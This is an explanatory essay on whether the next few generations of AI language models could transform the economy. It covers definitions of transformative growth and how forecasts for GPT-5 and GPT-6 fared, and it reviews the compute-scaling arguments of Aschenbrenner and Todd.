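# Could the next few generations of AI models transform the economy?

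## What "economically transformative" means and how a better model could bring it about

The most capable AI systems in wide use are large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text, and increasingly from images, sound and computer code, and can then answer questions, write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading models and periodically release more capable successors. Researchers, economists and investors disagree about how the next few generations would affect the economy. Some expect a modest lift to growth, and others expect growth faster than any large country has ever sustained.

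In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, people on the internet forum LessWrong discussed which version of GPT could have an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution. One of them had written that "basically, GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it". In the thread *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI*, others named the years by which they gave such a system a 10, 50 and 90% chance of existing. One participant's 50% year was 2022 and another's was 2030. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and national growth rates showed no visible break afterwards, so the question now concerns later models.

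### Models and the measures of their ability

A model generation is a major step in a developer's main line of models, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The numbers are product names and don't correspond to a fixed amount of progress. Forecasters have sometimes used generations as a unit because training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, rose about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the discussion of the essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one reader calculated that its forecast put transformative AI about five such jumps beyond GPT-4, and thought that two was reasonable. Another participant replied that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was perhaps nearer a thousandfold if better training methods are counted as extra compute. People who forecast in generations may therefore mean different amounts of progress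 by the term.

Developers can also often get better answers from the same generation of model by increasing its inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it answers or works. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, which works longer on each question, to the standard reasoning version in 67.8% of comparisons. These better answers cost more to produce, which matters when a firm wants millions of them.

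A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, but developers can tune a model to a known test, and test questions tend to be tidier than real work. Two other measures are meant to address the limits of single tests. The first comes from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. Newer models have since gone further. The five hours is the time skilled people would need, not the time the model spends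 working. Because the model fails as often as it succeeds on METR's own tasks of that length, the figure also doesn't mean that an employer could hand it any five-hour job.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so a ten-point rise means that a model got better but doesn't translate directly into hours of work or dollars of output.

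### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and "real" GDP is that value adjusted for inflation. Gross world product is the equivalent for the whole world. Real GDP divided by population is GDP per person, the usual rough measure of living standards. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise while GDP per person hardly changes, for example if AI let people produce 10% more per hour and they worked 10% fewer hours.

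Labour productivity itself has several sources. RAND, the American policy research organisation, divides its growth into better labour quality (a more skilled workforce), capital deepening (more equipment per hour of work) and a residual, total factor productivity or TFP. In the usual notation,

$$g_{Y/H} = g_A + \alpha\, g_{K/H} + (1-\alpha)\, g_q$$

where $g$ means annual growth, $Y$ is output, $H$ hours worked, $K$ capital, $q$ labour quality, $A$ TFP, and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third in rich countries. If capital per hour grows by 3% a year, capital deepening adds about 1 percentage point to productivity growth. TFP is whatever remains: the gain from doing more with the same labour and capital. For AI the division matters a good deal, because a country that fills up with data centres can raise its output per hour through capital deepening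 alone, before AI has improved how anyone works.

### How much growth counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. His colleague Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers took the term to mean something far milder. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions", so electricity and the computer don't meet this standard.

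People usually quantify the comparison by the change in growth rates. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives typical growth as 0.3% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 3% after it. Another tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year, which is the threshold Davidson (2021) uses for "explosive growth" in gross world product in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require world output in some year to exceed 130% of its highest previous level, which rules out a rebound from a disaster. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate a threshold of ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy puts this at 20% because he starts from American output per person, which grew about 2% a year. His figure is below 30%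 largely because the 3% figure for the world includes population growth.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a public wager on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year, relative to its previous peak, by the end of 2033. This condition is milder than Davidson's because it requires a lower growth rate, for less time and in only one country. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15% a year, which puts the wager's threshold at the top of his range.

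Economists often use much smaller numbers. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, calls AI transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical rate, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If past American TFP growth is taken as roughly 1% a year, that means 3 to 5% a year, which would be extraordinary by modern standards but still far below 30%. A still smaller figure is an extra 1 to 2 percentage points of growth a year. In a scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, which *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises, AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and also permanently adds 1 percentage point to the growth rate, so output nearly doubles in 20 years.

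That scenario contains two kinds of gain. The 18% is a level effect, meaning the economy reaches a higher level and growth then returns to its old pace. The extra point is a growth effect, which keeps compounding. A level effect can look like a growth effect while it is under way, so a few years of fast growth are not enough to tell which has happened.

Because growth compounds, the differences between the bars are larger than they look. At an annual growth rate $g$, an economy doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years.

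| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | US output per person over the 20th century |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times | World output since 1900; the US path plus 1 point |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 times | The US path plus 2 points |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | China's average over its fastest decades |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 times | The bar in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, if it lasted |
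| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times | Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu |

The growth rates in the middle of this table have some historical precedent. The US national accounts show real GDP rising by about 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943. Population growth takes off roughly a point, which still leaves the best of those years above 15% per person. This growth came from putting idle workers and factories onto war production, and it ended with the war, so a single year above 15% is possible without new technology. The fastest-growing East Asian economies had many years of double-digit growth, and China's best years since 1980 reached about 14 or 15%. These economies were catching up and could import machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. A country at the frontier can't do that, and Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, point out in a 2023 essay that trend growth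 per person in the leading economy has never passed 3% a year. No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year.

Meeting the two thresholds would also take very different AI. The 18% gain in Baily and his co-authors' scenario requires only that people who do cognitive work become 30% more productive, assuming such work makes up about 60% of the economy. Davidson thinks 30% growth would require AI that can replace people in most jobs, including frontier research, starting companies and running factories. Someone can consistently expect the 18% gain and doubt the 30% growth, but people who forecast either one may well call it "transformative".

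### From a better model to a larger economy

The route from model to economy has several links. Developers spend more compute and find better methods; the model becomes more capable; it does real work reliably; firms adopt it and change how they operate; output rises. Sarma and colleagues compress this into capability, deployment and transformation, and observe that computer scientists usually forecast the first while economists forecast the last. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. (Language models drafted most of that RAND text and its human authors checked it, so it serves better as a guide to other people's research than as evidence in its own right.)

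Each further advance in compute and methods costs more and may improve models less. According to an industry analysis quoted by Ramani and Wang, another tenfold increase in compute would take hundreds of billions of dollars in extra hardware and was "not practical". Spending since then has weakened the financial objection. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a survey by the European think tank CFG, counted nearly $170 billion of AI spending by Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon in the first three quarters of 2024 and expected more than $250 billion in 2025. Ramani and Wang also worried that developers would run short of good training text, a problem that larger budgets do not solve.

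A capable model may also be too unreliable to do a whole job. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The whole job then succeeds only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). At 99.9% a step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Real jobs allow for checking and repair, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows why a model can impress in a demonstration and still need a person to supervise it. A participant in the 2020 LessWrong thread gave the example of driverless cars: five teams completed a US government desert race for them in 2005, but Waymo didn't begin tests on public roads without a safety driver until 2017. Ramani and Wang add that much of what experts know is not written down anywhere, so a model cannot learn it from text. Models' abilities are uneven, but CFG argue that one should look at the peaks,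 since users can choose to apply a model only where it is strong. That works much better when a firm can separate those parts of a job than when one weak step spoils the rest.

For a better model to transform the economy, firms have to adopt it. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades, according to studies that Sarma and colleagues cite. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. But redesigning a firm's work around a chatbot is much harder than trying one. Laws, professional rules and reluctance can also slow adoption. Sufficiently capable AI might do some of the reorganising itself, in which case electrification would be a poor guide to how long the gains will take.

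Even with wide adoption, output may rise by much less than the improvement in the tasks that AI performs. Ramani and Wang imagine an economy with two activities, writing and construction, in which a hundredfold gain in writing speed might only double the size of the economy. The sum is simple if people want the two in fixed proportions and half of all labour goes into each. Let $s$ be the share of labour in the improved activity and $k$ the speed-up. Once workers have moved to where they are needed, output rises by a factor of

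$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k} = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 1.98$$

Even infinitely fast writing would only double output. Construction is the bottleneck task here, the one that AI cannot yet do and that limits everything depending on it. The timing of the doubling matters as much as its size. Doubling over ten years means growth of about 7% a year, while doubling over thirty means 2.3%, which few people would see as a revolution. The example makes the extreme assumption that tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. Besiroglu argues against Clancy that a large enough supply of AI labour can partly make up for the tasks AI cannot do.

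The links can also form a loop. Higher output pays for more computers, and if AI systems can do research, they can improve both the computers and the software that runs on them. Davidson compares this with the long period when new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up until families in richer countries began to have fewer children in the late 19th century. His mechanism requires AI that can do nearly all the work of finding ideas and putting them to use. If some essential part of the research still needs people, the supply of people may again limit growth.

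## What was forecast for GPT-5 and what its release brought

In 2020 forecasters had very little evidence of how better models might grow the economy. They did have OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which reported the scores of eight models of different sizes on dozens of language tests. Several people extrapolated those scores to models that did not exist yet.

### Extending GPT-3's test scores

The most detailed attempt was Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden rejected the obvious method of plotting score against model size and extending the line, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, about 1.4 to a word). That was more text than was efficient for the small models, so they did unusually well for their size. A line through the points would therefore understate what a bigger,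 efficiently trained model could gain.

He used the models' loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If $p(x_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t)$$

Finnveden first fitted a curve for how test scores rose as loss fell. He then used a published scaling law, a formula relating loss to a model's size and its data, to estimate the training compute needed to reach a given loss. A model with $N$ parameters (its adjustable numbers) that reads $D$ tokens once needs about $6ND$ operations of training compute. The method's weak point is its assumption that two models with equal loss do equally well on the tests, regardless of how they reached that loss.

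He also rescaled every score so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1, which puts 75% accuracy on a yes-or-no test at 0.5. He grouped the tests into eleven categories and weighted each category equally, so that the ten arithmetic tests, on which only the largest models had suddenly improved, wouldn't make the whole average seem to accelerate. Because noisy data don't show where a curve will bend, he fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and treated the S-curves as his middle guess.

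On these fits, near-perfect scores would require at least a thousand times more compute than GPT-3, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware might cut the cost to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. He expected such a model to be easy to adapt to customer service, telemarketing, booking and scheduling, and research chores such as finding citations or writing routine code, though rolling it out could take years. It would probably not automate most economic activity. Even perfect scores would be little evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

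He compared the result with a draft forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate for the size of a transformative model was close to the point where the tests would be nearly solved. But her 80% range ran from roughly the size of GPT-3 to about three million times that, so the agreement is weak evidence.

A language-technology researcher who commented on the forecast doubted that anyone could learn much about jobs from the tests. Human scores on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, were imperfect partly because the people labelling the questions disagreed. A model could match those scores and still be too unreliable to employ, and Google's T5 had already roughly matched them. Finnveden replied that many existing services make mistakes more than 1% of the time, and that an error rate of 0.1 to 1% would be good enough for the jobs on his list.

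*Predictions for GPT-N*, also from 2020, used a much rougher method, which was to judge by eye whether each score's curve was flattening as models grew. It concluded that about half the tested skills would gain little from larger models, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short description. A commenter pointed out that accuracy can't pass 100%, so every such curve must flatten eventually. Another commenter predicted that the next big GPT-like model would have one to five trillion parameters and would come from Nvidia, Amazon, Google or another large company before the end of 2020. Betting money made this commenter nervous, so they declined an even-odds bet that OpenAI would not be its maker.

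Finnveden later checked his curves against newer models. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) he added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and its average score was on the trend. He found this slightly disappointing, because two years of better training methods should have put it above the trend. In May 2023 he added GPT-4, for which OpenAI had published only four of the more than twenty test results he needed. GPT-4 scored above his curve on grade-school science questions, on it for HellaSwag and below it on the other two. Its average was again on the trend, a little lower than he had expected.

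Participants in the LessWrong thread on transformative GPTs forecast economic effects directly from compute, without first forecasting test results. They were asked to assume that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be transformative, and that models a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would follow within months. One participant, who defined "transformative" as permanently raising world growth to between three and ten times its old rate, gave a 10% chance of this by 2024, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. In this participant's middle scenario, computers would run call centres entirely by the end of 2023. By about 2026, the world economy would be growing 5–10% a year and Nvidia would be worth more than $5 trillion.

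The participant whose 50% year was 2022 gave 2021 as the 10% year and 2025 as the 90% year. Someone objected that this left less than 10% for all the possible causes of failure combined: scaling might not work, the engineering might be too hard, chip factories might not keep up, or a war might intervene. The objector put their combined probability at 50% or more. The participant replied that the 90% applied only if both assumptions held.

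### What people expected between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's leaders talked about GPT-5 often, but mostly in terms nobody could check. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. A year later, at Stanford, he was almost certain that it would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made a more specific prediction in June 2024. She compared GPT-4 to a bright high-school student and said that the next generation, about a year and a half away, would have PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks. In February 2025 Altman described GPT-5 as a system that would combine OpenAI's language models with its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

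The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the language-model approach, predicted in early 2024 that GPT-5 would either not be released that year or be disappointing. In January 2025 he predicted that no "GPT-5 level" model would appear that year either, defining such a model as one the AI community would agree was a huge leap across the board.

Other forecasts concerned the training run. In a passage reproduced in *GPT-6*, the blog Astral Codex Ten assumed that each generation costs about 30 times as much as the last, which gave $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. The same assumption implies $2.5 billion for GPT-5. The blog added that these figures were for full generational steps, whatever OpenAI named its products. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that unless GPT-5 could help with research, progress would slow for a while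 towards its historical pace and come mostly from better software. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected in 2024 that the trend would continue to 2027.

### The release

OpenAI presented GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as something like a PhD-level expert in any subject. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes the release as a family of models and a router, a program that decides which model should answer each prompt. The router failed for part of the first day, which Altman later said made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked, and restored it for paying customers after protests. Some charts in the launch presentation had bars of the wrong height.

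Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* argued that such reactions mistook a botched release for a bad model. The title refers to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed American investors in January 2025. The essay argued that GPT-5's stronger versions, unlike R1, were the best available in their classes. Use of OpenAI's products had risen, and the stock market had hardly reacted. Even so, policymakers in Washington were quickly concluding that AI would not improve much further.

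The measurements support the essay's claims about capability. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Few tests are useful for comparing the two, because later models came close to full marks on most tests that GPT-3 could do at all. METR's time horizon, which covers all three models, grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second step took about 29 months and the first about 33, so the time horizon doubled roughly every six months in both.

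METR has since revised its set of tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes and GPT-4 one of 3.5 minutes, a gain of about 60-fold. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which would still leave a gain of about 50-fold. The exact multiple therefore depends heavily on the tasks, but none of these versions shows a stall. Epoch also compared the two steps on ordinary tests and found large gains in both, but this comparison is weaker because Epoch picked tests that were prominent in each period and on which the earlier model had struggled.

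### Why a large gain felt small

When GPT-5 came out, few people who followed AI closely were still comparing it with GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3 in between, and other companies had released strong models of their own. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Epoch Capabilities Index scores of about 126 for GPT-4, about 142 for o1 and 150 for GPT-5. About two thirds of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had therefore been available since o1's release in December 2024.

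This explanation fits enthusiasts better than the general public. Altman said after the launch that fewer than 1% of free users had been using reasoning models on a given day, and that the share had since risen to 7%. For most of the other free users, GPT-5 was a chance to try a much better model than they were used to. But the router was broken on the first day, and many people cared more about the old model's tone than about GPT-5's mathematical ability.

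GPT-5 also broke the pattern of each whole-number version using roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than even GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

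Epoch's explanation is based on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training, the developer teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind the reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

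OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments to do this well, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster next to a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These are all outside estimates, and training compute is itself hard to define. If a large model writes training material for a small one, it's unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

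### Version numbers as a unit

Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had kept that name, "GPT-5" would have been a very large model, released in February 2025, that was disappointing at code. The August 2025 model might well have been called "GPT-6", and optimistic forecasts for GPT-6 would then have been judged a year earlier, even though every model's measured performance would have been the same.

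Comparing generations can also make progress seem to slow when it is speeding up, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. Epoch's September 2026 page on the model lists its Capabilities Index score as 167, 17 points above GPT-5. That gain was smaller than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it took 13 months rather than 29, so the yearly gain rose from about 10 points to almost 16.

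The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, to GPT-6 Astra was again modest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scores Astra at 53 on its own index, six points above Sol and level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On factual questions, the rate at which Astra answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance fell from 92% to 51%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for Sol, in a little over half the time Sol took.

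However, Artificial Analysis found Astra about 45 Elo points worse than Sol on tasks adapted from real work in 44 occupations. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point gap means Astra would win about 44% of them against Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work. Either way, an employer could not rely on the version number to choose between them.

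### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Could it fail? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, 2020: average test scores follow a curve in compute | Yes | On the curve for PaLM and GPT-4, slightly below it after allowing for better methods |
| *Predictions for GPT-N*, 2020: little gain on HellaSwag from larger models | Yes | Wrong: GPT-3 scored 79% and GPT-4 95% |
| Commenter, 2020: another company releases the next big model that year | Yes | Wrong |
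| LessWrong participant, 2020: no people in call centres by the end of 2023, world growth of 5–10% by about 2026 | Yes | Wrong on both; the 50% year, 2030, is still open |
| Altman, 2024: GPT-5 a lot smarter than GPT-4 | Hardly | True on every broad measure |
| Murati, 2024: PhD-level on specific tasks in about 18 months | Partly | True of science exams, unclear for research work |
| Marcus, 2025: no leap that the community agrees on in 2025 | Partly | Right by his own test |
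| *GPT-6*: about $2.5 billion to train GPT-5, by its rule | Yes, for a full generation | Far too high for the model that got the name |
| *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* | Partly | Compute growth slowed before GPT-5; capability has not slowed since |
| Epoch AI, 2025: GPT-6 probably uses more training compute than GPT-4.5 | Yes | Awaits a good estimate for Astra |

Marcus deserves credit for predicting the reception, which most people at OpenAI evidently did not. But his test depended on a consensus of opinion. A model that follows several good intermediate ones can fail that test even if it is far ahead of GPT-4, so his success is only weak evidence of whether progress had slowed.

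Finnveden has the best record of those who forecast from data, and he was most accurate where he claimed least. His curves held for two more generations of models. His caution about the economy has held too, although the researcher who disputed the tests deserves some of the credit, because models now do very well on most of them while people still do much of the work on his list. Price has not been the obstacle he feared. He thought that a cost of 1 cent a word could rule out many menial uses. Astra's list price is $50 per million output tokens, or 200 tokens for a cent, close to the 250 that a cent bought from GPT-3 in 2020. However, a reasoning model produces many tokens that the user never reads, which raises the cost of each useful word.

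The LessWrong scenario with 2030 as its 50% year was roughly right about when investment would come, but wrong about the economic growth that was supposed to accompany it. Nvidia did pass $5 trillion in market value in October 2025, while world growth stayed at about 3%. The forecast from the participant who chose 2022 depended on someone releasing a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months, which nobody did.

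The claim that prompted the thread, that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough, is the hardest to grade, because no outcome could disprove a "might" and Astra came out only in September 2026. With a hundredfold increase in training compute per generation, GPT-6 in the 2020 sense meant a model trained with a million times GPT-3's, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, and nobody is known to have trained one.

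## The case that the next few model generations will transform the economy

Most people who expect AI to transform the economy soon base their case on past trends rather than version numbers. They point out that the inputs to AI have grown quickly and steadily for more than a decade, and that models have improved with each tenfold increase in those inputs. They argue that a few more years of this growth would produce AI that can do most of the work a person can do from home with a computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, after OpenAI fired him. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, wrote a fuller version in 2025, after reasoning models had changed part of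 the argument.

### Counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner's opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It could barely keep a story going for a few sentences, and he compares it to a preschooler. Four years later, GPT-4 scored higher than most high-school students on their exams. He works out how much the inputs grew between the two models and how long they would take to grow by the same factor again. He measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase is 2 and a threefold increase is about 0.5.

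GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Researchers also found better methods, which reach the same performance with less compute. Aschenbrenner puts the trend in this algorithmic efficiency at half an order of magnitude a year, about the same as the trend in compute. A method that halves the compute a model needs is as good as twice as many chips, so he multiplies the two to get "effective compute". In orders of magnitude, they add:

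| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

His best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is a little high. At half an order of magnitude a year each, the two sources add up to 4 over four years, so reaching 5 would require one of them to grow faster than its trend. For compute, that would mean a single cluster of chips costing $100 billion or more.

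Aschenbrenner adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers improved its results on mathematics problems more than a tenfold increase in compute would. METR found that GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of computer tasks in its raw form, 20% with the training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools. He couldn't convert all such gains into effective compute, so he treats them as additional to the 5 orders of magnitude.

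He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of thinking. In the board game Hex, a program with a tenth of the training compute needed about 16 times more compute during play to make up for it. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth about 1,000 times more training compute, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

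This part of the forecast has been accurate. Models that reason at length and operate a computer are now standard products, which they were not in mid-2024. The compute part has been less accurate, since GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the model before it.

### From a better model to a remote worker

Aschenbrenner thinks AI could transform the economy by becoming what he calls a drop-in remote worker. This AI system would join a company like a new employee, read its documents, message its colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. Firms have to redesign work around today's models, which is slow, but they would only have to hire the remote worker. He therefore thinks it could arrive before firms have finished adapting to weaker models, in which case the economic gain would come late and fairly suddenly.

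This is proponents' best answer to the objection that electricity spread slowly through factories. It also makes their view harder to test, because it predicts modest gains from current models. Todd likewise expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, with software, scientific research and AI research changing first. He cites an estimate that about a third of all work tasks could be done remotely on a computer, and that automating them could more than double the size of the economy.

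Aschenbrenner predicted that the economic value models generate would grow tenfold every year or two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that put the growth of AI companies' revenue at about threefold a year, with Anthropic growing faster. Threefold a year is ninefold in two years, close to the slow end of Aschenbrenner's range. Revenue is an imperfect measure of economic value, since customers may gain much more than they pay, or less.

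### What reasoning models added

Todd's extrapolation uses nearly the same rates. In it, training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Over five years, that is about a 250,000-fold increase, close to the 300,000-fold increase he estimates between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected someone to have trained a model with that much more effective compute than GPT-4 by around 2028.

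The main change from 2024 was the outlook for training data. Aschenbrenner had conceded "a very real chance" that progress would stall when developers ran out of internet text, in which case language models might matter about as much as the internet did. By 2025 developers had a partial solution. They give a model many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and reinforce the chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. The improved model can solve harder problems, which produces more correct reasoning to train on. DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million of compute on this stage for R1. Todd reasoned that the method could be scaled up much further, because the largest companies could spend $1 billion on it.

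He also expected small gains in reliability to have large effects, because errors compound over the steps of a long job. A model that makes slightly fewer errors can become useful for a whole class of work without getting much smarter.

Todd projected that by the end of 2026 models would have a time horizon of about six hours on METR's tasks. His projection was too low: in May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. He was less sure about work where nobody can quickly check the answer, such as business strategy. He thought training on easily checked work would improve models at this work to some degree, and he called how much a crucial question.

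The projection depends heavily on how fast efficiency really improves. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. With compute growing fourfold a year, these lead to very different totals:

| Efficiency gain a year | Source of the estimate | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 8,000 times |
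| 2.5 times | Pre-training, frontier models | 100,000 times |
| 3 times | Pre-training, earlier estimate | 250,000 times |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 100 million times |

The tenfold estimate includes some of what Aschenbrenner counts separately as unhobbling, so it isn't directly comparable to the others. The gap between the first two rows suggests that many improvements help only in large models. If so, progress in methods will slow when growth in compute slows, and the two inputs are less independent than adding them together implies.

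### Why holders expect a window before about 2030

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Todd thinks the inputs can keep growing like this for long. Todd estimated that training a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford. (This assumes efficiency gains. A critic calculated that reaching the equivalent size with raw compute alone would take about $360 billion of hardware.) Another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and two further generations would require trillions. Electricity and chip factories set limits at around the same time. So does the supply of researchers, because new ideas get harder to find and AI companies can't keep multiplying their staff as OpenAI did when it grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

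Todd expected growth in effective compute to slow sometime between 2028 and 2032. The slowdown would be large. If compute and efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If each grows by 50% a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold, and an increase that used to take two and a half years takes nearly seven.

This is why Aschenbrenner no longer thinks it arbitrary to single out one decade for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could fully do his job or his friends' jobs. He now thinks people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. If AGI needs between 0 and 15 more orders of magnitude, with every value equally likely, then gaining 5 in four years gives a one-in-three chance of reaching AGI in that time. Ordinary improvement in computer chips, which Aschenbrenner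 puts at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, would take more than thirty years to provide the same 5.

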